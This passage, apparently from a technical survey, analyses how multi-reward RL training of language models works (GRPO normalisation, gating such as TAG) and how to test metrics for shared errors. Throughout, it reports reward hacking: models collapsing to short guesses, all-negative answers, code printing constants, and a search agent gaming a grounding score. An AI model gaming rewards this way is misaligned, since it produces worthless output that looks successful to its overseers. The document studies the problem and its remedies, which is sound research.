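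*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, uses a related condition with rewards closer to the leaflet task. It gives each caption one score for the share of its claims that are correct, one for its coverage of a reference caption, and one for its language, which combines clarity, fluency and coherence. The language score counts only if the caption's length is within set limits relative to the reference, because very short captions can score higher on correctness and very long ones can score higher on coverage. The paper normalises the three scores separately and reports that this works better than plain GRPO.

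### Variants that bring the variance back

Later methods adjust the normalisation, and some of them undo its main effect. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each standardised component by its standard deviation, on the reasoning that a larger spread indicates a stronger learning signal. Writing $w_k$ for the designer's weights, their advantage is

$$A^{\mathrm{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(R_k-\operatorname{mean}(R_k))}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

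Each $\sigma_k$ in the numerator cancels the one inside $A_k$, which leaves the centred raw sum that GRPO uses. Within a prompt, the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore again have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with that sum. The update differs from GRPO's only in size. It is 0.85 times as large in this example and smaller still when components conflict, so prompts on which the rewards disagree count for less. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy, high-variance reward may receive too much weight.

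*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the raw sum, and divides it by the square root of the summed correlations between the components. In its example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the summed covariances and so dominates GRPO's denominator. Using correlations removes that dominance from the denominator, but the same reward still dominates the numerator, which determines which outputs training reinforces.

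Both methods did well in their own tests. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate across four programming benchmarks at every model size. With a 7B model, it reached 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. The designers of these experiments chose the rewards' ranges or weights deliberately, so it may well have been appropriate for a component with more spread to have more influence. That is less likely when someone adds two off-the-shelf metrics whose scales were not chosen with the combination in mind.

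*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate normalisation but reduces a component's weight as its average approaches its maximum. The simplest version multiplies the weight by the share of the range still to be gained, so a format score averaging 0.95 out of 1 would keep 5% of its weight and a correctness score averaging 0.4 would keep 60%. On mathematical reasoning, this beat GDPO for correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, mostly from single training runs. But a low average doesn't guarantee that a score can still improve, so the method may shift weight towards a metric that is badly calibrated.

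### Mixed results, and a cost

Other groups' results with per-component normalisation are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that accuracy held near its peak when two rewards, one of them a measure of the model's own certainty, were normalised separately during training, but peaked early and drifted down when they were added at their original scales. On scientific questions, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference between GDPO and summed GRPO on two Qwen models, with overall scores of 63.3 against 63.2 on one and 68.0 against 68.7 on the other, though GDPO led by 45.0 to 41.4 on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

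In tests on mathematical problems, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they trained Qwen3-4B with GDPO. The model kept 97.8% of its answers within the length limit but got only 13.4% right, down from 25.8% before training. When they normalised each reward separately but left out GDPO's batch step, accuracy was 38.8%, almost the same as when they summed the raw rewards (39.0%). Separate normalisation alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. The more likely cause is the batch step, or the way Jiang and colleagues implemented it, even though Liu and colleagues had found that the batch step made training more stable.

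*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on training, describes four variants of GDPO as diluting the signal for correctness. None beat a baseline in which the other rewards depended on correctness. This is weak evidence about the method, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Dilution can still happen. Suppose four answers to the leaflet question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for faithfulness, and 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 for language. Adding the raw scores ranks the answers by faithfulness. Standardising each component first gives the 0.03 range in language the same weight as the 0.6 range in faithfulness. Because the two orders are opposite, the components cancel and all four answers get an advantage of zero. If current models write so fluently that the remaining differences in a language score are mostly noise, normalisation gives that noise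 as much weight as faithfulness.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for ordinary GRPO. The lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so cutting the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold if nothing else changes. Separate normalisation applies the same division by standard deviation to every component. A designer should therefore check that a component's differences within a group are large enough to be meaningful before giving it equal influence.

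### Equal influence over a shared artefact

Normalisation sets how much each component counts without changing what it measures. In the shared-artefact model, copying accounted for two thirds of each metric's variance, so the two metrics correlated at 0.67. Both already had the same spread, and normalising them changes nothing. The formula gives each a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.67}{2}}=0.91$$

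with the advantage, higher than the 0.71 of two uncorrelated metrics. Judged by how well the components share the training signal, this composite looks excellent. Yet the same advantage correlates 0.89 with copying and only 0.22 with each quality.

Correlated components can also outweigh an independent one. Suppose a designer normalises and adds together two faithfulness checks that correlate at 0.67 and a language score that correlates with neither. By the general form of the theorem, each faithfulness check correlates with the advantage at 0.80 and the language score at 0.48. If the checks agree because both reward copied wording, the second check has mostly added weight to copying.

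## How the easiest component takes over

A component can take over because it is easier to satisfy than the others, even when its scores vary less. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using rewards that are each 0 or 1. The primary reward scores the designer's main goal, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward scores a secondary goal, such as brevity. They proved that in a simple model GRPO ends up optimizing only the easier reward, and they saw much the same when they trained language models on mathematics and programming.

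### A model with an easy reward and a hard one

In the model, a policy chooses among three actions for a single prompt. The null action earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward $R_A$, and with probability $\eta$ it also earns the primary reward $R_P$. The primary action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns $R_P$ alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

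Here $\eta$ is the compatibility of the two rewards, the chance that one response satisfies both, and $\rho$ is the primary success rate, which is low when the primary task is hard. The table gives the chance of each outcome and the expected value of $R_P+R_A$ for $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$.

| Action | Both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
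| Primary | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The auxiliary action has the higher expected sum although the primary task succeeds nine times out of ten. Write $f(R_P,R_A)$ for the rule that combines the rewards. If $f$ is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two values doesn't change the result, the auxiliary action's lead is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big).$$

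With probability $\eta$ both actions earn both rewards, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only if it succeeds. The auxiliary action's lead in expected reward therefore comes entirely from failed attempts at the primary task, and here it is $0.9\times0.1\times1=0.09$. A symmetric rule gives a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same reward, but the short wrong answer can be produced more reliably.

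### The first theorem

Theorem 1 covers any symmetric rule that gives a higher score for satisfying one reward than for satisfying none, and at least as high a score for satisfying two as for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the probability of the auxiliary action tends to 1 for any initial policy. The proof replaces each random GRPO update with its average.

For a method that follows expected reward exactly, the lead in the formula is essentially enough to prove the result. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so Li and colleagues also need the fact that an output's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other rewards in the group stay the same. Comparing the two actions case by case then shows that the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage under every policy. Because advantages within a group sum to zero, the auxiliary action's average advantage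 must be positive and the primary action's negative once the null action has nearly disappeared.

The primary action can still become more likely early in training, because training updates a common action more often than a rare one. Li and colleagues simulated the example above from a policy that chose the null action 50% of the time, the auxiliary action 5% and the primary action 45%. The primary action became more likely at first, but after about 10,200 updates the auxiliary action had reached 99%. A case with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$ took a million updates. The theorem describes where training ends, so a real run of a few hundred steps might stop well before then.

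The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately. In simulations with groups of eight and $\rho=0.9$, MO-GRPO also ended at the auxiliary action when $\eta$ was 0.1, but stayed with the primary action from the same starting policy when $\eta$ was 0.2. When $\eta$ was above about 0.18, the result depended on the starting policy. Even a policy that initially chose the primary action 50% of the time and the auxiliary action 20% ended at the auxiliary action when $\eta$ was 0.2. Standardising the rewards separately can therefore protect the primary reward in this model, but only if the two rewards are compatible enough and the starting policy is favourable.

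The model also fixes $\eta$, so the policy can't learn to satisfy both rewards more often. A language model, however, might learn to solve problems briefly, which would raise both rewards.

### When the takeover is a legitimate choice

Choosing the easy reward isn't always a mistake. Suppose the designer truly values the primary reward at $w_P$ and the auxiliary reward at $w_A$. The primary action is then worth more than the auxiliary one by

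$$(1-\eta)(\rho\,w_P-w_A).$$

Li and colleagues call the result multi-reward hacking only if the composite prefers an action that the designer values less. With true values of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\rho=0.9$, the primary action is worth 0.83 and the auxiliary action 0.19, so the takeover is hacking. If $\rho$ were only 0.1, then $\rho w_P$ would be 0.09, which is less than the auxiliary reward's value of 0.1, so even a designer who cares nine times as much about correctness should choose the auxiliary action. If the designer values both rewards equally, the takeover is not hacking at any $\rho$ below 1. If only the primary reward matters, it is hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero.

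### Training on correctness and brevity

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens in one setting and 1 for a negative final answer in another. The negative-answer reward was deliberately useless, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative.

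The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled responses is correct. The paper proposes the gated rule as a remedy.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, GRPO | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
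| Sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gated | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the reward was the sum of correctness and brevity, responses shrank to an average of nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the 1.7B model answered just "1". The model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every final answer became negative.

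The sum's score of 0.220 on Qwen3-4B is higher than the untrained model's 0.076 despite the collapse. But the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many of them were probably cut off. Training on correctness alone is therefore the fairer comparison.

Brevity took over because it is much easier to learn than correctness, not because its scores were more spread out. Before training, 1.1% of Qwen3-4B's responses were short and 4.9% were correct, so the standard deviations were 0.10 for brevity and 0.22 for correctness. These figures pool responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem, but they suggest that correctness initially had more influence on the total reward.

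The collapsed model scores well on the composite. All its responses are short and 20.7% are correct, so the two rewards sum to 1.21 on average. The model trained on correctness alone averages 0.70, with 50.3% of responses correct and 19.9% short. Optimisation therefore worked as intended, and the mistake was treating the two rewards as interchangeable.

### Rules that also failed

The minimum rule rewards a response only if it is both correct and short. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because brevity alone gets no reward, but training still collapsed to nine-token guesses. After training under the minimum rule, 20.5% of Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and short, compared with 33.2% under gating, so the gated model would score higher under the minimum rule than the model trained on it. A likely reason for the collapse is that the minimum rule gives no reward for a long correct solution, so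 the model can't learn to solve a problem first and shorten its working later.

The Lagrangian rule, adapted from earlier work on constrained training, raised the weight on the auxiliary reward while fewer than half the responses earned it and lowered the weight once more than half did. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps of that point, so the rest of training rewarded correctness alone, but accuracy didn't recover by the end of the run. A model that writes only nine-token guesses almost never samples a worked solution, so GRPO has almost none to reinforce. Li and colleagues set the constraint on the auxiliary reward, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if the constraint required a minimum level of correctness instead.

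A KL penalty didn't help either. At a strength of 0.01 the sum still collapsed, and at a strength of 1 the models barely learned anything.

### How standardisation erases a small weight

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight does not always prevent collapse. In the brevity setting, training Qwen3-4B with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity still produced a collapsed model, even though the weighted sum correctly ranks that model below one trained on correctness alone. The collapsed model earns an average of 0.28, while the other would earn 0.47.

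Li and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the auxiliary reward's weight when every answer in a group is wrong. The same cancellation occurs with Liu and colleagues' length reward. The next table shows the advantages in two groups of eight answers under these weights.

| Group of eight | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|
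| 1 correct and long, 1 wrong and short, 6 wrong and long | +2.63 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| 1 wrong and short, 7 wrong and long | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |

When the group contains a correct answer, the weight works as intended and the short wrong answer gets a slightly negative advantage. Without a correct answer, the short wrong one gets an advantage of +2.65, and would get the same if the weight were 0.001. Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. At 4.9% accuracy, about 67% of groups of eight have none if all problems are equally hard, and more do if difficulty varies.

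Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe in their model when no response can satisfy both rewards. The table gives the largest safe ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight. A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that even a ratio of 0.001 fails.

| Primary success rate $\rho$ | Without the division | GRPO, primary action ahead at the start | GRPO, auxiliary action ahead at the start |
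|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

No single weight is safe under GRPO if the training set includes hard problems. Without the division, a ratio below $\rho$ is always safe in the model, so combining a small weight with undivided advantages looks promising, although it would still fail on problems where $\rho$ is below the chosen ratio. Li and colleagues did not test this combination, because they trained without the division only at equal weights.

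A sweep on Qwen3-1.7B covered weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the auxiliary reward, which favored negative answers. Smaller weights delayed the takeover, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers and an accuracy of 2 to 3%, compared with 31% when the model was trained on the correctness reward alone.

The exception is Qwen3-4B in the same setting, where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked. Its pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 of correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. Scoring half the groups on correctness alone also worked there, although it failed in the other three settings. This may be because the larger model learned to solve problems before it had sampled many negative answers, which made up only 0.5% of its responses at the start. A weight that works for one model may not work for another.

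### Trust-Anchored Gating

The remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is satisfied:

$$R_{\mathrm{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

Li and colleagues used $\lambda=1$, which gives a short correct response a reward of 1, a long correct response 0.5 and a wrong response 0. This resembles the conditioned length reward that Liu and colleagues tested with GDPO. In the model with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the average reward is now 0.505 for the primary action and 0.1 for the auxiliary action. Under Theorem 2, GRPO then converges to the primary action from any starting policy, for any positive $\lambda$, provided $\eta<1$ and $\rho>0$.

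The gate requires a decision about which reward comes first, and the wrong order can be worse than averaging the two rewards. If brevity were the condition, the auxiliary action would earn 0.55 and the primary action 0.1. Under a plain average, they earn 0.55 and 0.505.

Most designers know which goal matters most, but TAG also includes a procedure for choosing the condition, which it calls the anchor. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting policy $\pi_0$ on each reward alone for 300 steps, giving a probe model $\pi_k$ for reward $k$. They then measure how far each probe has moved per token:

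$$\text{drift}_k=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)}{\text{average response length of }\pi_k}.$$

The reward with the smallest drift becomes the anchor. The idea is that an exploitable reward pushes the model into outputs it almost never wrote before, such as bare guesses, whereas learning to solve problems changes it less. This KL divergence is calculated on the probe's own outputs, where those unusual outputs appear. The reverse calculation, on the starting policy's outputs, largely misses them. If 5% of a probe's outputs use a new trick, the reverse calculation gives at most 0.051, however strange the trick is.

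In all eight comparisons on the two Qwen models, correctness drifted less per token than the auxiliary probe, which moved 2.8 to 23 times as far. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the drift was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity.

That result seems to depend on dividing by length. If the two probes wrote responses of about 328 and 9 tokens, as the fully trained models did, their total drifts would be about 95 and 31, and brevity would become the anchor. Dividing by length is reasonable because a long response has more places to differ, but the per-token drift measures how unusual a model's average token is rather than how much its behaviour has changed.

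Li and colleagues acknowledge that small drift doesn't prove that a reward matches the designer's goal. In their three-action model, the rule picks the reward whose favoured action was already more common. In the leaflet task, training a fluent model on a language score might hardly change the model, so the rule could wrongly make that score the anchor. Measuring drift might also miss copying, because Qwen3.5-9B already copied often before Pham and colleagues trained it.

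### How well gating worked

On Qwen3-4B, gating shortened responses by 44% relative to rewarding correctness alone and lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The share of responses that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% to 33.2%. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 all gave accuracies between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

Gating removes the credit for short wrong answers, but the model still writes them. Short wrong answers made up 37% of Qwen3-4B's responses after gated training, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. Presumably the model learned to be brief on problems it can solve and does the same on problems it can't. Most of these responses would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy fell by much less than 29 percentage points.

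Programming gave similar results. The primary reward was 1 if a program passed all its tests, and the auxiliary reward was 1 if it ran in under 60 milliseconds. Training Qwen3-4B on the sum of the two lowered its pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, while gating raised it to 0.595 and correctness alone raised it to 0.593. Some programs written by the model trained on the sum printed a constant without reading their input. But the sum and MO-GRPO produced nearly as many programs that were both correct and faster than a reference solution (20.1% and 20.8%) as gating did (21.5%), so gating's advantage came mostly from keeping slower correct programs.

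The collapse didn't always happen. When Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on easier problems with a brevity reward, several ungated rules kept accuracy between 55% and 62% because the models learned to reason within the 128-token limit. Gating raised accuracy to 65.7% and 62.7%, but rewarding only correctness raised it to 76.6% on both models. The Llama models started at about 50% and 55% accuracy, which means far fewer of their groups would have lacked a correct answer. This fits the standardisation explanation, although the models and data also differed in other ways.

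A takeover can also come late, so checking only the first half of a run can miss it. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on the sum of the correctness reward and the reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched that of training on correctness alone for most of the run and then fell to 4.4%.

The auxiliary rewards in all these experiments were synthetic, with a sharp threshold that a trivial output could meet. A language score has no such threshold, and a nine-token guess wouldn't necessarily get the maximum score. The theorems also assume exactly two binary rewards. TAG requires one goal that clearly comes first, and a designer who wants both fluency and support may not have one.

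### Easy rewards in code generation

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) saw a related pattern in *Beyond Execution*, with rewards that programmers use in practice. They trained two diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, to generate Python code. The main reward was the share of tests each program passed. They added rewards for the right format, valid syntax, a good score from an automatic code checker and similarity to a reference solution.

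The format and syntax rewards rose quickly to near their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. The total reward grew with each added component, mostly because of the easy ones. Ouyang and colleagues call this a potential "reward dominance" effect. The word "potential" is justified, because a format reward that every output earns does not affect GRPO's advantages, however large its share of the total.

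Held-out results are mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, DiffuCoder solved 14.9% after training on the test reward alone and 8.4% to 10.8% with the composite rewards. The other model, Dream-Coder, improved from 3.6% to between 3.9% and 11.1%.

Takeover doesn't fully explain DiffuCoder's decline. Training on the format reward alone gave 14.0%, but training on format plus tests gave 8.9%. If takeover were the whole explanation, the second result should have been close to 14.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, Dream-Coder's results suggest that easy rewards can help when a model passes too few tests to learn from them.

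### A search agent rewarded for grounded answers

A case closer to the leaflet task comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for relevant passages. A reward for correct answers alone had stalled, so Verma used a weighted sum of five parts:

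- F1, the word overlap between the answer and the correct one.
- Grounding, which compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages.
- A penalty for the number of searches.
- A penalty for repeated searches.
- A penalty for malformed search commands.

The grounding term is a surface faithfulness check, and it adds to the total reward whether or not the answer is correct. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 that had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding stood at about 88%. Accuracy was therefore already falling by step 1,000, though Verma places the split between reward and accuracy around step 1,302. Step 1,302 is instead when training collapsed completely, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit didn't help, and the collapse recurred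 at step 1,416.

By step 1,000 the agent was making only about one search per question. It may have learned to search once and build an answer from the wording of the results, which would satisfy grounding and avoid the search penalties. Verma doesn't measure copying, so this is a guess.

Verma replaced the sum with a gated reward,

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

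where $B$ is the grounding reward minus the penalties. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F_1=0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. Unlike TAG's binary gate, it gives partial credit to answers that are partly right. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

The gate also switches off the penalties, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for repeated or malformed searches. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the other components. In that case, Verma recommends first training on example solutions, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

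Both gates need a correct answer for comparison. Verma's gated reward would give "Adults should take one tablet twice a day" little credit for its perfect grounding when the question is about a child, but only if someone had already written the right answer for the leaflet.

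## Testing independence from scores already collected

If two metrics' scores correlate at 0.67 across a set of outputs, the metrics may still make a good pair, because two accurate measures of the same quality also correlate. A good pair has unrelated errors, and checking for that requires some record of each output's true quality.

### Conditional independence and partial correlation

Metrics $M_1$ and $M_2$ are conditionally independent given the intended property $Q$ if

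$$p(m_1,m_2\mid q)=p(m_1\mid q)\,p(m_2\mid q)$$

for every value $q$ that occurs, so the scores are unrelated among outputs of exactly equal quality.

The partial correlation is easier to calculate. It removes from each metric whatever a straight-line fit on quality predicts, and correlates what is left. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the metrics and $r_{1Q}$ and $r_{2Q}$ are their correlations with quality,

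$$r_{12\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1Q}\,r_{2Q}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1Q}^2)(1-r_{2Q}^2)}}.$$

For jointly normal variables, this is zero exactly when the metrics are conditionally independent (Shah and Peters, 2018, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*).

Two metrics can correlate at 0.67 because both measure quality or because both measure copied wording. If each metric is quality plus its own noise, and quality accounts for two thirds of the variance, each correlates 0.82 with quality. Their partial correlation controlling for quality is then $(0.67-0.82^2)/(1-0.82^2)=0$. If each metric is instead copied wording plus its own noise, and copied wording is unrelated to quality, both correlations with quality are 0 and the partial correlation stays at 0.67. Adding the metrics together is a good idea in the first case, but in the second the sum measures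 copying.

For a language score and a faithfulness check, the designer has to control for both fluency and support. In the earlier model, where two such metrics share an artefact, this adjustment raises their correlation from 0.67 to 0.80. It removes the variation due to fluency and support, each of which affects only one of the metrics, so the shared artefact accounts for more of the variation that remains.

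### Noise in the ratings looks like shared error

Nobody has perfect quality ratings. The reliability $\alpha$ of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. With $\alpha=0.67$, each metric in world A correlates only $0.82\sqrt{0.67}=0.67$ with the rating, and the partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.67-0.67^2}{1-0.67^2}=0.40.$$

The metrics still have no shared error, but they remain correlated after controlling for a noisy rating because this removes only part of the variation in quality. The table shows the partial correlation at different rating reliabilities.

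| Reliability of the ratings | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A (metrics share quality) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0 |
| World B (metrics share an artefact) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A residual correlation of 0.4 therefore proves nothing by itself. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The correlation between the two was 0.49. It fell to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, and to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature.

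More data makes the false alarm more likely, because the spurious correlation stays the same size while its margin of error shrinks. With 1,000 rated outputs, the correlation of 0.17 that remains in world A at a reliability of 0.9 would be highly statistically significant.

More reliable ratings of the control variable always reduce the spurious correlation if nothing else changes. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace that pattern to an assumption that the predictor and the control variable are equally reliable.

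If the designer knows the reliability, the correction is simple. Writing $r_{1R}$ and $r_{2R}$ for the metrics' correlations with the rating,

$$\hat r_{12\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1R}\,r_{2R}/\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1R}^2/\alpha)(1-r_{2R}^2/\alpha)}}.$$

This gives 0 in world A and 0.67 in world B. To estimate $\alpha$, two people can rate the same outputs independently. If their ratings are equally noisy and their mistakes are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability. The corrected value is sensitive to this estimate. In world A, estimating the reliability at 0.8 instead of 0.67 would give 0.25, and estimating it at 0.6 would give −0.29.

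Afrin and Shihab use two ratings more directly, for scores on a common scale. Subtracting a rating from a metric's score gives an estimate of that metric's error. If the same rating is used for both metrics, its noise enters both estimates and looks exactly like an error the metrics share. Using a separate, independent rating for each metric avoids this. In world A, the correlation between the estimated errors is 0.5 with one rating and 0 with two. Afrin and Shihab recommend ratings that come from different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, because two similar judges could make the same mistakes.

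Neither correction helps if the ratings contain the artefact. If the raters in world B gave copied text higher marks, controlling for their ratings would remove some of the shared error along with quality, and the metrics would look more independent than they are.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed another test in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It is a table of all the correlations between measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. If the measures work, two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than their scores for different traits.

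Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to summarisation in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They began with the expert ratings in *SummEval*, treating the experts as the methods and the rated dimensions as the traits. The table shows two experts and two dimensions from their matrix. The diagonal entries are each rating's reliability, and the other numbers are rank correlations (Kendall's tau).

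| | Consistency, expert 1 | Fluency, expert 1 | Consistency, expert 2 | Fluency, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, expert 1 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fluency, expert 1 | | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Consistency, expert 2 | | | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Fluency, expert 2 | | | | 0.96 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the matrix. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, whether those traits are measured by the same method or by different ones.

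Factual consistency passes, because the experts' agreement on it (0.74) is higher than every correlation between consistency and fluency. Fluency fails, because the first expert's fluency ratings correlate more strongly with the second expert's consistency ratings (0.64) than with the second expert's fluency ratings (0.53). The data cover only 17 summarisation systems, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a designer who used one expert's fluency ratings to validate a language score might partly be validating it against factual consistency.

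Xiao and colleagues found a clearer problem with G-Eval, which prompts a language model to score each dimension. The GPT-4 version of its coherence score correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. G-Eval's scores for different dimensions often correlated above 0.70 with one another, and often more strongly than with other methods' scores for the same dimension. A composite of four such scores may therefore measure little more than one general impression.

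The matrix is good at revealing a bias specific to one method, such as a judge that scores every dimension by overall impression. It is less good at detecting copying, which can raise scores from several methods at once. All the correlations between fluency and support would then rise, but they would also rise if the more fluent outputs really were better supported.

### The effective number of metrics

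Designers often want a single number for how much a set of metrics overlaps. One comes from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Any set of $K$ standardised metrics can be re-expressed as $K$ uncorrelated combinations, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ are the variances of these combinations. The effective number is

$$K_{\text{eig}}=\frac{\big(\sum_l\lambda_l\big)^2}{\sum_l\lambda_l^2}.$$

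The effective number of metrics equals $K$ if the metrics are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical up to scale. For two metrics that correlate at 0.67, the eigenvalues are 1.67 and 0.33, so the effective number is $4/(1.67^2+0.33^2)=1.4$.

The earlier formula for $K_{\text{eff}}$, which measures how precise the metrics' average is, gives 1.2 for the same pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses that formula and a third, $K$ divided by the largest eigenvalue, which also gives 1.2 here. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

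The effective number also depends on what goes into the matrix. It is 1.4 in both world A and world B when calculated from raw scores. When calculated from errors (the scores with quality removed), it is 2 in world A and 1.4 in world B.

One advantage of the eigenvalue version is that it depends on how the correlations are arranged. If two faithfulness checks correlate at 0.67 and a language score correlates with neither, the average correlation is 0.22 and $K_{\text{eig}}$ is 2.3. If all three metrics instead correlate with one another at 0.22, the average is the same, but $K_{\text{eig}}$ is 2.7.

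### How strongly language model judges share errors

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from panels of language models that judge the same items. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. A model's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority human label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

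Difficult items could explain part of the 0.39 correlation, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The shuffled errors correlated at 0.06, so difficulty measured this way accounts for little of the original correlation.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

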